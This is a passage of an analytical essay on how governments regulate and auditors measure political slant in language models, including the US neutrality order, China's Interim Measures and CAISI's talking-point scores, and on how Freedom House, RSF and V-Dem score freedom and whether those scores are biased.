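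Two qualifications narrow the neutrality principle considerably. It forbids developers only from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgements, so it doesn't seem to cover an unintended lean that a model picks up from its pretraining text. Developers may also encode such a judgement if the user prompts it or can readily find out about it. The order lets vendors meet the second condition by disclosing documents such as the system instructions or evaluation results. A model with a disclosed slant could therefore have a better claim to comply than one with a hidden slant, even if their answers were identical.

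The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The guidance restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes it read as less partisan than the order. It covers any language model that an agency buys, however the agency uses it. It exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there too, and it requires looser checks for models under a free open-source licence.

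Vendors show compliance mainly through paperwork. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or system, user guides and a way for users to report violations. For a more sensitive use, such as a public chatbot, an agency can also request the system instructions, a description of the content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. OMB gives paired prompts on political topics as an example of such a test.

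OMB sets no minimum score and no preferred test. GPT-5.5 did well on Anthropic's paired prompts and badly on the Washington Post's test, and OMB's guidance does not specify which result counts. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticizes OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies must amend only "to the extent practicable".

Agencies may also ask a vendor about changes it made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. As worded, that includes state governments such as California's as well as foreign governments such as China's. The list has no matching question about changes made to comply with federal rules, such as this one.

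Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Leading American companies have since agreed to submit models for government testing before release, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Those tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, not political content.

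### China's Interim Measures

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to that public. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve values that includes democracy, freedom and patriotism. A developer could not determine from the list alone how a model should answer a question about multi-party elections.

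The same article's bans are more specific. A model must not produce material that incites the subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. The article also bans "false and harmful information" and categories that many countries restrict in some form, such as the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred. Providers have to improve the accuracy of their models' output, but accuracy is not a defence against the other bans. For example, a correct answer about deaths in the famine of 1959–61 could still harm the country's image.

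Under Article 17, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), which summarizes an article in East Asia Forum, describes this as a state security review that every public-facing model must pass.

A technical standard that China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 sets numerical thresholds for these duties. The company prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model that refused all political questions would fail. The model must also give acceptable answers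 to at least 90% of a sample from a third, larger set. The company therefore has a reason to replace refusals with approved answers, and an audit that counts only refusals would miss this change.

Ordinary capability tests can also include official answers. In *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025), the China Media Project traces some Chinese benchmarks to hundreds of exam papers, including a mock civil service exam from Hebei province. Developers of major Chinese models have used such benchmarks, but Meta's Llama models have not been tested on them.

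### Purchasing conditions and market access

| | US order and OMB guidance | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Vendors that sell language models to federal agencies | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| Standard | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Core socialist values and a list of banned content |
| Approval before release | None | Security assessment and filing for services that can influence public opinion |
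| Penalty | Loss of the contract, with the vendor paying decommissioning costs | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |
| Legal remedy | No new enforceable rights, but a vendor can dispute a termination under existing contract law | Users can complain to regulators; companies can use administrative appeals and courts, which are under Party leadership |

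An American company that fails the federal standard can still sell the same model to customers other than the federal government, while a Chinese company that fails its assessment cannot lawfully launch the service. The Chinese government therefore has much more power over what the public can read. But both governments set the standard for acceptable output, and their officials interpret its vague terms, with an American agency deciding what counts as a dogma and a Chinese regulator deciding what harms the national image. Neither government uses a standard set outside it, such as one based on international human rights law.

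The Measures also matter for the distinction between information control and censorship. A Chinese model's refusal counts as censorship in the strict sense if it results from rules like these. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu have tested that causal claim. The American order could also lead to censorship, for instance if a developer weakened accurate answers about discrimination to keep federal contracts. To show that the order had this effect, an auditor would have to compare versions of a model from before and after it and rule out other reasons for the change.

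### Scoring models by Communist Party talking points

The US government uses a separate reference point for Chinese models. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (July 2025) reported on a government memo about tests in which the State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English and measuring how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions.

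The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published results of this kind two months later. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The political part had 190 free-response questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

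CAISI's measure is the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. In symbols, for Q questions,

score = (1/Q) Σ_q (talking points echoed in answer q / talking points listed for question q)

If a model repeats one of four listed points in one answer and neither of the two listed points in another, its score is (25% + 0%)/2 = 12.5%. The list is the reference point, and a score of zero means the model repeated nothing on it.

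NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* calls the listed narratives "inaccurate and misleading". The release does not name the people who made that judgement or explain how they chose the narratives. It says only that CAISI developed its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies.

The release's main political finding is that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American models did, but the underlying percentages are fairly low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2–3% for the American models. V3.1's rate in Chinese is thus four to six times the American models' rate, and its rate in English is about twice theirs.

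Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English when CAISI tested it in November 2025. It scored even lower in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had added questions and talking points before testing Kimi, so Kimi's 26% does not show that it is twice as censored as V3.1, which scored 12%.

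CAISI's later evaluations of Chinese models have focused on topics other than censorship. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards against misuse. Neither includes a censorship score, so all the published scores are for models released in 2025. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

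### What the score captures

CAISI labels its results "censorship", but the score counts only the listed talking points that a model repeats. Under the definition above, a model would score zero if it refused all 190 questions, or if it left out the main facts without using any listed talking point. The East Asia Forum article that IANS summarizes reports that DeepSeek's R1 refused or deflected roughly 85% of prompts on topics sensitive in China. That figure is compatible with a much lower CAISI score, because CAISI counts repeated talking points rather than refusals.

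The results also depend on which copy of a model the auditor uses. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, which bypasses any filters in DeepSeek's own app. The talking points it found must therefore come from the models themselves, even though the Interim Measures regulate public services in China and not private use abroad. However, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1 departed from a group of mostly Western models on 100 questions about China, while a version hosted by Amazon Web Services did not. CAISI acknowledges in its GLM-5.2 report that testing a developer's own service might give different results from testing downloaded weights.

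Research from outside the US government also finds a gap between Chinese and English. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from a Central European research institute, reports that significant CCP framing rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin across the ten topics where it was most common. Many of the questions concerned other countries' politics. Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics.

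Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organization, put more than 100 prompts to the chatbots DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen for its report *Controlling information in the age of AI*. The chatbots' answers in English, French and Japanese were nearly identical to those in Mandarin, possibly because a filter around a chatbot can block a topic in every language, whereas the weights reflect what the model learned in each language separately. If so, switching to English would help app users less than CAISI's figures suggest.

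The language gap alone does not show that the developer acted deliberately. Waight and colleagues found large amounts of state-coordinated media in Chinese-language training text, and a model could learn talking points from that material without being instructed to repeat them. But American developers also train on Chinese text, and their models scored only 2–3%, so the training text is probably not the whole explanation.

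### A list with only one government on it

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objects that CAISI "didn't test U.S. models for U.S. bias" and that outsiders cannot reproduce a private benchmark. Hartford has a stake in the dispute because he develops uncensored models and defends open ones, but he is right that CAISI treats American and foreign models differently. The centre's tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems but no equivalent task for American systems. The 2025 release also quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

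CAISI's defenders can reply that whether a claim is false doesn't depend on who selected it. A model's statement that the Chinese army killed nobody in Beijing in June 1989 would be false even if CAISI had a political motive for asking. CAISI also asked the American models the same questions. This reply is sound within limits, and it supports the finding that DeepSeek's models repeat more false CCP claims than American models do.

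CAISI's results do not show that DeepSeek's models repeat more government falsehoods in general. Suppose an auditor adds a list of false claims by the US government, such as the claim before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons. If American models echoed 12% of that list and DeepSeek's echoed 2%, each group would be repeating its own government's falsehoods. If both groups echoed 2%, only DeepSeek's models would show a home-government effect. CAISI's results are compatible with either outcome because the test covered only one government. The second seems more likely for a case like Iraq, because American newspapers and official inquiries exposed the error at length.

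The reply also covers only false claims, while CAISI's list includes "misleading" ones. China has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty, and its official propaganda often repeats this fact. If the list included a talking point like this, a model could lose marks for an accurate sentence.

Disputable items are unlikely to explain the whole gap in Chinese, where V3.1 scored at least 9 points above the American models (12 − 3). If every question had the same number of talking points, these items would have to make up at least 9% of the list, even if V3.1 echoed all of them and the American models none. The English gap is only 2–3 points, so a handful of badly chosen items could produce it. Anyone could check for such items if the list were public.

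Claims about sovereignty are harder still, because evidence alone cannot settle them. All six Chinese models failed Ko's benchmark on Taiwan. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max passed none of the ten questions in either language, while MiniMax M2 passed five in Chinese and six in English. R1's reasoning included the statement that Taiwan has been an inseparable part of China "since ancient times". An auditor can score the historical part of that statement as an error, since no government in mainland China ruled Taiwan before the late seventeenth century. But whether Taiwan is now part of China is a question of political status on which governments disagree, so the auditor can only report that part as agreement with Beijing.

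Vals AI, an American company that tests models, openly measures how pro-China their answers are. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) scores answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, favours government authority or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". An accurate answer can meet that definition, so a high score is evidence of slant but not necessarily of error. The results were mixed. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations and other bodies.

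## How do Freedom House and RSF score countries, and are the scores biased?

An auditor who does not want a government to decide which speech is acceptable might instead use scores published by two non-governmental organizations. Freedom House, in Washington, scores political rights and civil liberties in its annual report *Freedom in the World*. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), in Paris, ranks countries in its World Press Freedom Index. Both are expert-coded indices, meaning specialists answer a fixed list of questions about each country and the organization converts the answers into a number. Researchers have found good evidence that Freedom House favoured American allies during the Cold War, and weaker evidence that it has done so since. But each of these findings depends on a second index, which could also be biased.

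### Freedom House's 25 questions

Freedom House (2026) scores 195 countries and 13 territories on ten questions about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties. It gives each question 0 (least free) to 4 (most free) points, so the maximum total is 100. It can also subtract up to four points if a government is forcibly changing an area's ethnic make-up.

Only one of the 25 questions is mainly about the media. Analysts give it a single score from 0 to 4 that covers censorship, self-censorship, libel laws, violence against reporters, interference by owners and the selective placement of advertising.

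For the 2026 edition, 134 analysts drafted scores from news reports, academic work, reports by other organizations and contacts in the countries, then defended the scores at regional meetings with Freedom House staff and 28 outside advisers. The staff make the final decisions. Analysts start from the previous year's score and normally change it only if something has happened, such as a crackdown on the press. This makes the series stable, but a score that was too high ten years ago may stay too high if no later event prompts anyone to revisit it.

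Freedom House says it bases its standards largely on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. It applies these standards to every country regardless of culture or wealth. It also says it assumes that people are best able to achieve freedom in liberal democracies.

Freedom House labels a country Free, Partly Free or Not Free by converting each of the two totals into a rating from 1 to 7. In 2020 it stopped presenting these ratings as separate findings, but it still uses the same formula.

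| Rating | Political rights points | Civil liberties points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–40 | 53–60 |
| 2 | 30–35 | 44–52 |
| 3 | 24–29 | 35–43 |
| 4 | 18–23 | 26–34 |
| 5 | 12–17 | 17–25 |
| 6 | 6–11 | 8–16 |
| 7 | 5 or less | 0–7 |

*Freedom in the World* labels each country by the average of its two ratings. An average of 1.0–2.5 means Free, 3.0–5.0 Partly Free and 5.5–7.0 Not Free.

Hungary is close to the boundary between Partly Free and Free. Freedom House's *Hungary* (2026) gives the country 24 points for political rights and 41 for civil liberties, 65 in total. Both scores convert to a rating of 3, so the average is 3.0 and Hungary is Partly Free. Three more points for civil liberties would improve that rating to 2 and the average to 2.5, making Hungary Free with a total of 68. Yet a country with 23 points for political rights and 52 for civil liberties would be Partly Free with a total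 of 75, because its ratings of 4 and 2 average 3.0. A country can therefore have a better label than one with a higher total, so researchers comparing countries should use the points.

Hungary also shows how little the scores change from year to year. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025) gives it the same scores, 24 and 41, and the previous edition's total was also 65.

### RSF's five indicators and its count of abuses

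RSF scores 180 countries and territories from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). It selects journalists, academics and human rights defenders to answer a questionnaire, available in 25 languages, and separately counts attacks on journalists and media outlets. According to RSF's *Methodische Hinweise zur Erstellung der Rangliste der Pressefreiheit* (2026), five indicators contribute equally to the total, and all questions within an indicator have equal weight. The last two columns below follow from these rules.

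| Part of the score | Questions | Maximum contribution to the total | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political context | 35 | 20 | 0.57 |
| Legal framework | 26 | 20 | 0.77 |
| Economic context | 26 | 20 | 0.77 |
| Sociocultural context | 22 | 20 | 0.91 |
| Safety: questionnaire | 15 | 13.3 | 0.89 |
| Safety: count of abuses | none | 6.7 | none |

To count abuses, RSF multiplies the number of cases of each type by a coefficient for severity. A killing counts as 100, a kidnapping or disappearance as 50, and an imprisonment as 25 to 50 depending on its length. A physical assault, an arrest or the forced closure of a newsroom counts as 1. RSF gives much higher coefficients to violations of rights that the Geneva Conventions treat as inalienable. Shutting ten newspapers would therefore add less to this count than jailing one reporter for a month, although the closures should also affect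 the questionnaire answers.

RSF then adjusts the sum for population:

x = Σ_i k_i n_i / log₁₀(population)

Here n_i is the number of abuses of type i during the calendar year and k_i is the coefficient. Hungary has 9.6 million people, and the logarithm of that number is about 7, so one killing would make x ≈ 100/7 ≈ 14.3. India has roughly 150 times as many people, but the logarithm of its population is only about 9.2, so one killing there would make x ≈ 10.9. Dividing by the logarithm adjusts for population far less than a per-person rate would, so large countries tend to do worse on this part. RSF converts x into a score that is 100 when it has recorded no abuses and approaches 0 as abuses accumulate.

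As an invented example, suppose Hungary's respondents gave it 50 on politics, 60 on law, 50 on the economy, 70 on society and 80 on the safety questions. If RSF recorded no abuses, the abuse score would be 100, so the safety indicator would be (2/3) × 80 + (1/3) × 100 = 86.7 and the total would be (50 + 60 + 50 + 70 + 86.7)/5 = 63.3. That falls in RSF's middle band, "noticeable problems" (55 to 70). If the abuse score were 0 instead, the total would be 56.7, still in the same band.

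RSF introduced this system in 2022. Before then its scale was reversed, with 0 as the best score, and its questionnaire covered six criteria, including pluralism, self-censorship and infrastructure, according to DW Akademie, a German media development organization. When RSF (2022) published the new index, it advised care in comparing the results with those for 2021. Yet RSF (2026) says that the average score in 2026 is the lowest in the index's 25-year history, a comparison that spans the change of method. Comparisons with 2022, which also show a decline, are more reliable, though RSF has changed the number of questions since then too.

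Neither organization discloses everything a critic would need to repeat its work. Freedom House lists its analysts but does not identify who wrote which country report. RSF keeps its respondents' names secret because some could face prison or death for taking part. India's government has called the RSF index "non-transparent", and Newslaundry's *Press freedom index* (2023) reports that RSF described the complaint as an attempt to "destabilize" it. RSF has a good reason to withhold names, but that reason does not explain why it also withholds the number of respondents per country, which would help readers judge how much one opinion can affect a score.

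### Journalists killed in Gaza

The sharpest recent dispute is over Palestine's rank in RSF's 2026 index, where it is 156th, one place above India. In *Palestine freer for journalists than India* (2026), Newslaundry asked how a territory where Israeli forces had killed more than 220 journalists since October 2023 and bombed newsrooms could rank above India. Palestine rose seven places, which RSF attributes to the October 2025 ceasefire. India fell six places, mainly on the political, economic and legal indicators.

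Under RSF's weighting, the count of abuses can lower a country's total by at most 6.7 points, however many journalists are killed. A country with the worst possible abuse score, 0, can make up the loss by scoring 34 points higher on any one of the political, legal, economic or sociocultural indicators. Killings also affect respondents' answers, so their full effect is larger than 6.7 points, but even the worst possible result on the entire safety indicator lowers the total by only 20 points. RSF chose to weight the five indicators equally, but a reader who thinks every other freedom depends on survival would give safety more weight.

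A second issue is that RSF assigns an abuse to the country or territory where it happens, even if another government is responsible. When the Israeli army kills a reporter in Gaza, Palestine's score falls. Israel itself ranks 116th. Freedom House follows a similar rule. According to its *FAQ*, a state's air strikes or abductions abroad mainly affect the score of the country where people suffer them. The rule makes sense if the score is meant to describe conditions in a place, but it makes the score a poor measure of how a government treats journalists wherever it has power over them.

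The two sides also count deaths differently. RSF reports that at least 70 of the more than 220 journalists were killed while doing their work. Al Jazeera Journalism Review's *RSF's World Press Freedom Index* (2026) contrasts this with a list of 274 media personnel, 260 of them journalists, published by Al Jazeera and the Palestinian Journalists' Syndicate. RSF includes a death in its tally only when it can confirm a link to the person's journalism. The syndicate had earlier accused RSF of "whitewashing the image of the occupation", which RSF denies. In its reply to the review, RSF attributes the gap to its definition of a journalist, which it traces to the Munich Charter, a 1971 European statement of journalists' duties and rights.

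This strict rule makes counts more comparable, but it can introduce error where evidence is hard to obtain. Israel bars foreign reporters from entering Gaza independently, and investigators cannot easily establish why a particular person died in a bombardment. The count will therefore miss more work-related killings in Gaza than in a country where the police open a file on each death. But the abuse count has a low weight, so correcting it would change Palestine's total very little.

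Al Jazeera Journalism Review also objects that RSF's political questions treat national and local governments as the main threat, which does not fit a territory under occupation. RSF's published description of the political indicator does mention pressure from "other political actors", so the fault, if there is one, is in how individual questions are worded. The review wrongly describes RSF's panel of methodological experts as European, when it includes academics from Miami and Cape Town. Al Jazeera is also not a detached critic, since it has lost staff in Gaza and was the main target of a 2024 Israeli law against foreign broadcasters. RSF points out that Israel has fallen 30 places since 2022, when it ranked 86th.

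### Freedom from the state or from owners and advertisers

Older criticism concerns what the indices mean by a free press. In *Media Freedom Indexes in Democracies* (2016), Ewa Sapiezynska and Claudia Lagos examine Poland and Chile and argue that the indices concentrate on interference by the state. An index that defines freedom only as the absence of state control would not lower a country's score because reporters can't publish stories that would upset the owner or a large advertiser, a few companies own nearly all the media, or large groups of citizens have no access.

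Both current methods partly address this criticism. Freedom House asks whether owners skew coverage to suit their business or political interests, and RSF's economic indicator covers advertisers, business partners and owners. The weights are still open to dispute, because owners and advertisers share one of RSF's five indicators with government subsidies and corruption, and at Freedom House they are only part of a question worth 4 points in 100. A critic who thinks concentrated ownership is the main problem in Chile could agree with the answer to every question and still reject the total score.

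*The RSF ranking and the blind spots of the non-Western world* (2026), published in the French geopolitics magazine *Conflits*, makes the broader claim that RSF treats one Western model, in which the press confronts the state, as a universal norm. In some countries, according to the article, the media also serve national cohesion and stability. This is an honest disagreement about values, but the argument would also excuse a government that jailed critics for the sake of stability. The article's call for a separate diagnosis of each country instead of a single ranking is more persuasive, since a war, a bankrupt newspaper industry and a dictatorship can all lead to similar total scores.

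The article's other evidence is weaker. It describes the low rank of the United Arab Emirates as hard to understand because no professional journalist appears to be in prison there, while Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso imprison journalists and rank higher. A low number of prisoners can mean that the state tolerates criticism, or that nobody dares to publish any. This is the problem of the "unobserved population" from the study of media slant. RSF can count the journalists a state has punished, but not the articles that people were too afraid to publish. The questionnaire is meant to fill this gap, which is a reason to give it more weight than the count.

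*Freedom House Turns Partisan* (2018), published by the Heritage Foundation, a US think tank, accuses Freedom House of bias against conservative parties in the United States, Britain, Israel, Denmark and Poland. Its examples include Freedom House's criticism of American laws that weaken trade unions, Danish rules that let the state confiscate assets from wealthier refugees, and an Israeli law on foreign-funded organizations. Heritage argues that these are ordinary policy choices on which supporters of democracy disagree, and that Freedom House takes them out of political debate by calling them human rights issues.

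This objection is partly to the standard itself. Freedom House's questions cover the right to strike, the treatment of refugees and equality for LGBT people, so a government that restricts any of these can lose points even if most voters support the restriction. Freedom House can reply that the Universal Declaration includes asylum and trade unions, and that rights exist to limit what majorities may do. But the Declaration doesn't specify how large a refugee's welfare payment should be, and the analysts' own politics could affect how they score such details.

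Heritage's evidence does not show how much political bias affected Freedom House's scores. Most of its examples are sentences from Freedom House's country reports, and the only rating change it cites is Israel's, from 2 to 3 on civil liberties. A proper test would compare the points Freedom House deducted for similar acts by left-wing and right-wing governments. Heritage looked only at conservative governments and chose cases to illustrate its argument.

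Freedom House responds to accusations of political bias by pointing to its procedures. It vets analysts for bias before hiring them, requires them to cite events to justify score changes, and compares scores across countries and years. These steps can catch a careless or eccentric analyst, but they are less effective against an outlook shared by its analysts, advisers and staff.

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World* gives each of 208 countries and territories one of five marks for media freedom, so an average of more than 40 share each mark. Hungary's media regulator, the National Media and Infocommunications Authority, points out in *Evaluation of Media Freedom Reports Published in 2025* (2025) that Hungary and India had the same mark, although Freedom House reported death threats and violence against journalists in India. The regulator has an interest in the matter, since Freedom House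 and RSF both criticize Hungary's treatment of the media. But RSF's finer scale does separate the two countries, ranking Hungary 74th and India 157th in 2026.

### Do American allies score too high?

Freedom House long relied heavily on US government funding, until the Trump administration froze foreign assistance in early 2025. Critics had suspected for decades that it scored US allies too generously. To test this, a researcher needs an estimate of how free those countries really were.

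Steiner (2011), in *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores*, compared each country's Freedom House score with its score on other democracy indices, then tested whether measures of the country's relationship with the United States could explain the difference. If Freedom House made only random errors, the difference should be unrelated to American ties. For the years up to 1988, Steiner found consistent evidence of a substantial bias in favour of countries close to the United States. From 1989 on, the estimates pointed to a smaller bias and varied more with the method. The journal version (2016) reaches much the same conclusion.

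A gap of this kind can arise without anyone favouring an ally on purpose. Until its 2018 edition, Freedom House could give extra points to traditional monarchies that had no parties or real elections but consulted the public in some other way. Saudi Arabia and several other Gulf monarchies are American partners, so a rule like this could raise the scores of US allies.

A later study, Royce's *Freedom House Ratings' Distortion by US Attitude* (2026), reports a much larger effect. Royce compared Freedom House with Polity, an American data set that classifies political regimes mainly by how countries choose their leaders and how far institutions constrain them. He used arms transfers and votes in the UN General Assembly as signs of alignment with Washington. He estimates that the American attitude to a country affects its Freedom House score about half as strongly as its type of regime does,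 and nearly as strongly in recent years. In some cases, according to Royce, the distortion can make a very democratic state look very authoritarian.

Royce works at HSE University in Moscow and published in a Russian journal. Russia has outlawed Freedom House as an "undesirable organization", and the journal marks the name with a notice saying so. A Russian scholar would find it risky to publish the opposite conclusion. That risk is a reason to repeat the calculation outside Russia, but it does not show an error in the calculation.

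A better reason for caution is that Royce compares Freedom House with Polity, and the two indices measure different things. Civil liberties make up 60 of Freedom House's 100 points, while Polity barely measures them. If two countries have the same elections and checks on the executive, but only one allows free worship, private property and independent courts, Freedom House will score that one higher. If countries with such liberties also tend to vote with the United States at the UN, Royce's method will count the difference as bias. This may explain part of the effect he finds, though it is hard to see how it could explain all of it if the effect is as large as he reports.

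Steiner and Royce also disagree about the trend. Steiner found that the bias shrank after the Cold War, while Royce found that it has been growing. Both could be right, since Steiner's manuscript dates from 2012 and doesn't cover later years. Steiner's Cold War result is more secure because it held across several comparisons.

### Every test needs another index

These tests have a common limit that more data would not remove. Let F be a country's true level of freedom and U the strength of its ties with the United States. Suppose Freedom House's score is F + aU and the other index's score is F + bU, plus random errors. The difference is

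(F + aU) − (F + bU) = (a − b)U

The researcher can estimate only a − b, the difference between the two indices' biases. An estimate of 2 could mean that Freedom House adds 2 points per unit of American ties and the other index is neutral (a = 2, b = 0), or that Freedom House is neutral and the other index subtracts 2 points (a = 0, b = −2). An estimate of 0 could mean that both are neutral or that both favour American allies equally.

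Steiner states this assumption openly, and he makes it easier to accept by comparing Freedom House with several other indices. If Freedom House is more generous to American allies than all the others, its defenders have to argue that all the others err in the same direction. Royce's main comparison uses Polity, whose producers have received CIA funding through a research programme on political instability. If Polity also favours American allies, b is positive and the true bias in Freedom House is larger than Royce's estimate.

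*The Early Rise of US Government Hostility Towards Post-Soviet Russia*, another 2026 article by Royce, uses the gap between Freedom House and Polity scores as a measure of Washington's attitude to Russia. This is legitimate if the earlier study established that American attitudes cause the gap, but the later article can't support that claim because its measure assumes it.

Steiner acknowledges that Kenneth Bollen and Pamela Paxton had already tried another approach, using statistical models to separate what several measures of democracy have in common from what is specific to each rater. This avoids treating any one index as the truth, but it makes the common part the reference point, including any error that all the raters share.

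### Why agreement is weak evidence

Defenders can point out that the indices largely agree with each other. In a 2016 study of the validity of press freedom ratings, Justin Martin, Dalia Abbas and Ralph Martins compared RSF's scores with those from Freedom House's former press freedom index for each year from 2002 to 2014, covering 135 countries in 2002 and at least 162 in later years. The Freedom House index was separate from *Freedom in the World* and, according to Freedom House, used 23 questions about the legal, political and economic environment.

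Martin, Abbas and Martins expected the two sets of scores to converge as the internet made attacks on journalists easier to document. The correlation did grow significantly stronger, mainly because RSF's scores moved towards Freedom House's. Better information should improve both indices, but it might have changed RSF's scores more if they started with larger errors. Alternatively, RSF's respondents and staff might have come to share Freedom House's view of what matters.

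Agreement between two indices can even increase as their accuracy falls, so a researcher who could see only the indices would think that they had improved. Suppose countries' true freedom has a variance of 1 and each index adds an independent error with a variance of 0.5. The correlation between the indices is then 1/1.5 = 0.67, and each has a correlation of 1/√1.5 = 0.82 with the truth. Now add a bias that both indices share, with a variance of 0.5 and no relation to true freedom. The correlation between the indices rises to 1.5/2 = 0.75, while the correlation of each with the truth falls to 1/√2 = 0.71.

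Freedom House and RSF could plausibly share errors. Freedom House's analysts read other organizations' reports, and RSF's respondents can do the same. Both organizations also draw on journalists, academics and human rights activists, who may hold similar views about press freedom. Other indices reuse existing data. The National Media and Infocommunications Authority notes that Article 19, a London-based organization, builds its *Global Expression Report* from 25 indicators produced by the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem). Citing both the report and V-Dem as independent confirmation would therefore count the same experts twice.

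Martin, Abbas and Martins also found that both press indices correlate with the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlation alone doesn't show whether richer and better-educated countries really have freer media, whether raters give them the benefit of the doubt, as *Conflits* suspects, or both.

### V-Dem's model of its experts

V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, expects experts to disagree and tries to measure how they differ. It usually tries to recruit at least five experts for each question about a country, and they answer independently. V-Dem keeps their individual answers and uses a statistical model to estimate the underlying value they are rating. Freedom House's analysts instead settle disagreements in a meeting, so outsiders cannot see how large they were.

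Suppose the question concerns government censorship and experts answer on a scale from 0 to 4. The model assumes that each country has a true position z on a continuous scale and that expert r perceives it with some error. Each expert also has personal thresholds, the points at which he or she moves from one answer to the next. The probability that expert r gives answer k is

P(answer = k) = Φ((τ_{r,k+1} − z)/σ_r) − Φ((τ_{r,k} − z)/σ_r)

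Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and τ_{r,k} is the expert's threshold for moving up to answer k. The lowest answer has no lower limit, and the highest has no upper limit. The parameter σ_r describes how erratic the expert is. An expert whose answers fit poorly with the others' gets a high σ_r and has less influence on the result.

For example, suppose a country's true position is 0.5. Anna moves from answer 2 to answer 3 at 0.2, and Boris, who is stricter, moves at 0.8. If both perceive the country perfectly, Anna will answer 3 and Boris 2, even though they agree about the facts. A simple average of their answers is 2.5, but with more experts the average would depend on what share of them happened to be strict. Once the model has estimated Anna's and Boris's thresholds, it can treat their answers as consistent.

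The thresholds are hard to estimate because the formula contains only the difference τ − z. If the experts on Hungary all have thresholds 0.3 higher than the experts on Chile, they will give the same answers as if both groups were equally strict and Hungary were 0.3 less free. So V-Dem asks some experts to score more than one country. If Anna scores both Hungary and Chile, the comparison between her two answers does not depend on how strict she is, and her answers help put the two countries' other experts on one scale.

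Too few experts know several countries well, so V-Dem also uses anchoring vignettes, a technique that Gary King and colleagues introduced to survey research in 2004. A vignette is a short description of an invented country, such as one whose government withdraws its advertising from critical newspapers but does not arrest anybody. Every expert who scores it has the same facts, so if Anna answers 3 and Boris 2, they are applying different thresholds. This helps to establish measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in every group, here the experts on different countries.

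V-Dem publishes an uncertainty range for each estimate, which widens when its experts disagree or are few. Freedom House and RSF publish single numbers, so a reader of RSF's ranking cannot tell whether the one-place gap between Palestine and India reflects a real difference. In V-Dem's data, a reader can see when two countries' ranges overlap and the difference between them may not be real.

V-Dem's model cannot correct an error that all the experts make. If they all consider private ownership of the media harmless, they will agree about the countries and the vignettes, and the model will make no adjustment. It corrects for differences in how experts use a scale, so it also cannot be used to check whether V-Dem chose the right questions or combined them properly.

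Vignettes also work only if experts judge real countries by the same standards as invented ones. An opponent of Viktor Orbán's government might score an unnamed country fairly and Hungary harshly. If all the experts on Hungary shared that hostility, the vignettes would not reveal it. Scores from an expert who rated both Hungary and other countries might reveal it, but only if that expert did not share the hostility.

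Standards can also change over time. In a 2024 article on democratic backsliding, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert judgements with more objective indicators, such as whether governments lose elections. They found little sign in these indicators of the worldwide decline that experts have reported. Little and Meng suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of news coverage about threats to democracy. Such a gradual shift would affect experts on many countries at once, and it would appear in the model's estimates as a real loss of freedom.

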